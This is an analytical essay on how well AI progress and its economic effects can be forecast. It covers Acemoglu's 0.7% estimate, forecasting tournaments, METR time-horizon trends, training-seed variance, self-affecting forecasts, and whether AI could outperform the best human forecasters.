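Most of these forecasts start from what AI can do now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that this works for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but not for those it can't do at all, which he expects to bring most of the future economic gains. His main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. It multiplies four early figures:

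- Language models can help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages.
- Automation would be worth the cost for 23% of those.
- It would save about 30% of the labour cost of each automated task.
- Labour makes up about half of the total cost.

The first two figures give 4.6% of tasks, the last two give a saving of 15%, and 4.6% of 15% is about 0.7%. The result depends heavily on the first two figures. If AI could help with 60% of tasks and 80% of those were worth automating, the same calculation would give 7.2%, about ten times as much. The 23% figure came from a study of computer vision, so it may not apply to language models.

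Past forecasts give Erdil's argument some support. Frey and Osborne assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write rules for it, and language models have since learned many tasks without such rules. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng listed what AI could do and did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. The reversal in the link between exposure and wages suggests that this kind of mistake can make a forecast wrong about which workers will be affected, as well as about how large the effect will be.

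But his alternative is far less precise. He starts from the computing power evolution might have needed to produce the human brain, at most about 10⁴⁵ operations. He assumes that people have used up to 10³⁰ so far, and that finding an equally good learning method will take an amount between these figures, with each power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding such a method by then. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because the calculation leaves out ways to trade one use of computing power for another. The calculation also doesn't cover how quickly companies would adopt a system that used the method.

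Lund and colleagues defend using exposure scores, which are based on present capabilities, as signals of where to look rather than as forecasts, and they say researchers should keep updating them. This approach fits the record over a year or two, when most of the economy has changed little. Erdil's objection is much stronger over ten years, because the tasks AI can do are likely to change more than the tasks in the economy.

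Acemoglu's estimate and much more ambitious forecasts both allowed for no visible effect on GDP by 2026, so the lack of one doesn't show which is right. A better early test would be whether companies are starting to use AI for tasks that raters in 2023 judged it couldn't speed up. If they are, calculations that keep the share of tasks at 20% will be too low, even if their other figures are accurate for today's uses.

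## Is the ceiling on AI forecasts set by data, by methods or by chance?

People could have forecast AI capabilities noticeably better in recent years with information that was already public, so poor methods explain part of the error. For forecasts two or three years ahead, the bigger problem is probably that AI progress has changed pace too few times for anyone to learn how often that happens. Forecasts of AI's effects are limited more by missing information, and nobody can measure how much chance affects the outcome.

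These answers come from four tests: varying the method while keeping the data fixed, adding cases, adding features, and repeating the same process. The Dutch births study nearly completed them.

### Same public facts, different forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the four AI results that later occurred, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups had largely the same public facts, so at least one group used them badly. But the disagreement alone establishes only a small minimum learning error. If two people with the same information give an event probabilities p and q, their average learning error is at least ((p − q)/2)². Across the four questions, this minimum averages less than 0.01, compared with Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and about 0.82 for the superforecasters.

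The rest could be bad luck or a mistake that both groups made. Specialists who spoke to Astral Codex Ten disagreed. Some thought the misses since 2022 might be one large failure that affected every AI question, and expected more normal results later. Others suspected that the usual method of starting from how often similar things have happened works worse for AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws. Even if they are right, reasoning from a big idea may not work in other fields. The climate experts in the same tournament also expected fast progress, and did worse than the superforecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture.

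Specific mistakes are better evidence of learning error, because one can ask whether anybody could have corrected them at the time. For example, researchers who barely tune their small models see no scaling law, but thorough tuning reveals one that predicts larger models well. Thorough tuning takes more training runs, so it adds data as well as changing the method, but developers can do those runs whenever they like.

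Todd describes a mistake he could have corrected without new data. He hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. S-shaped curves allow for this, and Ruan and colleagues published forecasts based on them in 2024, so the method was available when Todd made his first forecasts in March 2025.

His other mistake was to forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster one. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that. A sceptic could reply that this is hindsight, since he came to trust the faster trend after watching it continue for a year.

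The sceptic is partly right about early 2025. Suppose the time horizon will double either two or four times in the coming year, with equal probability. A forecast of three doublings will miss by one, giving a squared error of 1. A forecast of two or of four has an even chance of missing by two, so its average squared error is 2. Todd's halfway forecasts may therefore have been the best he could make with what he knew, even though they were bound to look wrong later.

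That excuse is much weaker for the LEAP panel's 2026 forecasts, because the faster trend had by then lasted well over a year. Hindsight also doesn't explain why the AI Digest's readers did so well, because they registered their forecasts around the start of 2025.

### Too few changes of pace

Ruan and colleagues used about 100 public models, but these amounted to far fewer than 100 independent cases because developers adopt each other's methods, so one discovery can raise the scores of many models at once. A forecaster looking more than a year ahead also needs to know how often the pace of progress changes, and each change provides only one case for estimating this.

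METR's record goes back to 2019 and appears to contain one change of pace, in 2024. If such changes come at random and at a constant average rate, one change in seven years is consistent with an average rate anywhere from one every 280 years to one every 15 months (a 95% interval). The chance of another change in the next two years could therefore be below 1% or as high as 80%. A better formula can't narrow this range much, because the record contains too little information about the rate.

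A new trend is also hard to recognise at first. Suppose the doubling time falls from 200 days to 100, developers release a leading model every two months, and each measured horizon differs from the trend by about half a doubling. The table shows how clearly the growth rate calculated from the new models alone would stand out from the old rate.

| Time since the change | New models | Gap between the rates, in standard errors |
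|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4 | 1.4 |
| One year | 7 | 3.2 |
| Two years | 13 | 8.2 |

A gap of 1.4 standard errors could easily be noise, or a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, suggests that the measurement error for the latest models is closer to a full doubling. An error that large would halve the figures in the last column. Even a year of new models would then leave real doubt about whether the growth rate had changed, although the horizon would have grown nearly thirteenfold at the new rate, compared with three and a half times at the old one.

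### Inside information

Laboratory staff know about unreleased models, planned release dates and the results of small training runs, which must help them with some forecasting questions. When Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50% around the 2022 deadline, somebody at Google who knew the release date could have predicted the score almost exactly. An outsider who knew how good Minerva was, but thought it equally likely to come out before or after the deadline, could do no better than forecast the midpoint, 28.5%, which was certain to miss by more than 21 points.

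The same knowledge helps much less in forecasting when the record will pass 50%, because the outsider would have been wrong by only a few weeks. Inside information of this kind therefore mostly improves forecasts of specific dates and scores in the next few months.

Unreleased models can also give insiders earlier warning of a new trend. Anthropic's newest unreleased models, for example, raised the estimate of how much its progress had accelerated. But nobody knows yet whether this information helped the people who had it make better forecasts of 2027.

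Actual forecasts provide little evidence. Nobody appears to have scored laboratory staff against outsiders on the same resolved questions about AI. On the LEAP panel, company staff and academics gave similar forecasts on average, so any inside knowledge the staff had made little visible difference. Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups were too cautious. This might reflect inside knowledge, but leaders also have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and anyone who always predicted fast progress would have done fairly well in these years.

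Experiments with AI forecasters show more directly what information is worth, though on general questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which summarises 11 analyses by Metaculus, reports that removing web search from Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster made its Brier score on live questions 3.6 times as high. With search, it scored 0.100 on 64 live markets, so if both figures come from the same test, it scored about 0.36 without search. That is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%, so at least 0.11 of the increase came from giving confident answers without the facts, which is a fault of method.

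Metaculus also found that adjusting bots' probabilities after the event, using a curve fitted to their past results, improved their Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The curve uses no information about the questions themselves, so the whole gain comes from reducing learning error. GPT-4.5's Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.101, about six times this gain, so calibration alone can't bring such forecasts close to certainty.

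### Identical training runs

Repeating a training run with a different random seed is the only direct way to measure chance in AI progress. In DataDecide, scores on most tasks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Pimpale and colleagues' best method of forecasting benchmark scores typically missed by about 8.2 points. If the largest models vary as much as DataDecide's small ones, variation between seeds accounts for only about 6% of the squared error, since (2/8.2)² ≈ 0.06.

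Chance may matter even less for forecasts of the best score by any developer. If five developers each trained an equally good model, the best of the five scores would vary about a third less than a single score. Chance matters much more for an ability that is just beginning to appear, when half of the runs may succeed and half fail.

But changing the seed doesn't change when researchers think of a new method, whether their company gives them the computing power to try it, or whether it comes out before a deadline. Nobody can rerun the years before 2024 to see how often reasoning models would have arrived in 2022 or 2027 instead. The 6% is therefore an estimate of the effect of luck during training only, and the effect of luck in the research that precedes it could be much larger.

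### The same tests for effects

The choice of method also affects forecasts of effects, but the people who best predicted benchmark results weren't always the best at predicting effects. In the biology trial, superforecasters came much closer than virologists to the actual success rates. Starting from how often beginners succeed at difficult work may have helped them, while starting from past rates of progress made them too cautious about benchmarks. One trial is too little to establish this.

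The choice of method can determine whether AI appears to affect jobs at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree with Lambert and Schindler about how much of the fall in junior hiring is due to remote work. A more sophisticated method would have trouble settling this, because exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are so closely correlated.

Adding cases improves forecasts of AI's effects on single tasks or firms if the new cases resemble the ones that matter. More cases would not have fixed METR's second trial of programmers, because participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For effects on a whole economy, there is only one case, which is still in progress, and a few loose precedents such as electrification.

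New features look more promising. In the births study, asking people whether and when they intended to have children helped more than adding millions of people from government registers. Employers' hiring plans could similarly help forecast AI's effect on jobs, because firms make them months before the results appear in payroll records. But plans rarely reach more than a year or two ahead, and firms can't report how they will use the next models until they know what those models can do.

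Nobody can run a society twice from the same starting point. Comparing countries is a poor substitute, because they start out different and receive the same AI models at about the same time. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute is studying forecasting with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, because games can be repeated. Researchers can replay a saved game many times and count how often each outcome occurs. If an event happens in 30% of the replays, a forecaster who gave it 50% has a learning error of 0.04, however the original game ended. This method separates luck from bad judgement exactly, but only for forecasts about the game.

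### When decisions change the outcome

A forecast can also fail because people act on it, or on the evidence behind it. In 2026, several decisions delayed AI models that forecasters extrapolating trends might have expected sooner. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Later in September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

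A two-week pause has little effect on a long trend. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a 14-day delay leaves it about 7% shorter on any given date. Withholding a model for three months would leave it nearly 40% shorter, unless another company released an equally good one. The company would already have the model, so the forecast could be right about what AI can do but wrong about the best public score.

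These cases show that forecasters need to predict decisions as well as technology. They aren't evidence that published forecasts changed anything, because OpenAI acted on incidents and test results. Decisions can sometimes be predicted. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* credits *AI 2027* with anticipating something like the US government's decision to temporarily block the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable.

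When people respond to a forecast, the forecaster has to allow for the response. Suppose a serious accident has a 40% chance if nobody expects it, and every 10 percentage points in the published forecast lead the developer to take precautions that cut the chance by 5 points. Then the chance is 0.4 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast. Publishing 40% would reduce the true chance to 20%. The only forecast that stays correct once published is about 27%, the solution to p = 0.4 − 0.5p.

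Sometimes no forecast can stay correct once it is published. Suppose a developer pauses whenever the published chance of an event is above 30%, and that pausing cuts the true chance from 40% to 10%. Any forecast above 30% then makes the true chance 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 40%. Better data and more computing power can't solve this.

The forecaster can avoid the problem by giving one probability if the developer pauses and another if it doesn't. But only one of the two can be scored, and AI forecasters may be bad at these conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

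### Is there room above the best human forecasters?

A wider dispute is about whether good forecasters are already close to the limit for world events in general. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared markets with deliberately simple models. For American football, their model gave the home team a chance of winning of

0.58 + (R_A − R_B)/2

where 0.58 is how often home teams win, and R_A and R_B are the shares of their last 16 games won by the home team and the visitors. A home team with 12 wins would have an 83% chance against visitors with four. For films, the model used only the number of screens and the number of web searches in the week before opening. The baselines ignored even this, giving every home team the same chance and every film the same takings.

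| Root-mean-square error | Baseline | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, winning margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Films, natural logarithm of opening takings | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The simple models did only 3% worse than the market for football and 6% worse for films. Goel and colleagues suggest that prediction may have severe limits, and that two or three facts may provide nearly all of the accuracy anyone can achieve.

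Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, by Scott Alexander, replies that the size of the gain depends on the baseline. In football, moving from the simple model to the market improved the forecast by 0.4 points, half as much as learning which teams were playing. The model removed 11% of the baseline's squared error and the market removed 16%, which makes the market look much better than the 3% figure does. His reply is weaker for films, where the model removed 87% and the market 88%.

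Alexander also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. Goel and colleagues had anticipated this and looked separately at games between teams with winning records and teams with losing records. The Las Vegas market missed by 13.2 points in those games and the simple model by 13.5, so the gap remained small.

But a small gap between two methods doesn't show where the ceiling is, since both may miss the same things. Goel and colleagues checked whether knowing which teams were playing could improve on the market's forecast, and found that it couldn't. This rules out one obvious source of further accuracy, but not others.

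Daniel Reeves, who worked on the 2010 study and writes AGI Friday, now thinks most forecasting questions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting in the next couple of years, but allows that a true superintelligence might be different. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best people.

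He points out that Metaculus's professionals have already removed much more uncertainty than the football markets did. Their Brier score was 0.13 better than that of a forecaster who always answers 50%, while the markets' score was 0.04 better. Part of the professionals' lead may come simply from knowing that most questions resolve "no". If two-thirds do, as in Metaculus's bot tournament, always answering 33% gains about 0.03. The remaining 0.10 is still well above the markets' 0.04.

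Alexander then estimates the score at which AI might level off, on a scale where the professionals score 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and perfect foresight 100. He says some of these figures are guesses. He gets 56 if AI beats the best people by as much as markets beat simple models, and 65 if it beats the forecasting team Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary superforecasters.

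Both results fit a starting point of 50, the top of his range for the best human team. If scores rise linearly to 100 as the Brier score falls to zero, cutting the root-mean-square error by a fraction c changes a score of s to 100 − (100 − s)(1 − c)². The table shows the results for a starting point of 40 instead.

| Best human team | AI gains 3%, as in football | AI gains 6%, as in films | AI repeats Samotsvety's lead over professionals |
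|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44 | 47 | 45 |
| 50 | 53 | 56 | 65 |

The comparison with markets puts AI only 3 to 7 points above the best human team, which is close to what Reeves expects. Alexander thinks some people already have most of the 21-point lead that separates his 56 from the professionals' 35. The estimate of 65 depends on Samotsvety's own account of its record, which Alexander calls generous. He also considers chess, where computers kept improving long after they beat the world champion in 1997, but chess involves no luck and players can see the whole board.

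These comparisons measure past improvements, so they can't show where improvement stops, and the latest contests don't settle that either. Metaculus's bot team almost caught up with the professionals in the year to spring 2026, and another year at that pace would have taken it well past them. But Wilson reports that the change from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784), which could be the start of a plateau or one slow season.

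Some evidence also suggests that skill can matter a great deal. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Anyone who had studied only the ordinary forecasters might have mistaken their accuracy for the limit. But superforecasters may also look harder for information, so better reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

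Alexander suggests that some questions about AI might be unlike a football match, in that a genius who fully understood AI and economics might be able to answer them almost for certain. One such question is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That person would do better than today's forecasters, who disagree even about whether AI has reduced hiring so far. But the answer also depends on what companies and governments decide over the next 25 years, including how they respond to forecasts. For example, someone with perfect knowledge of scaling laws in 2025 could not have used it to predict which models OpenAI would hold back the following year.
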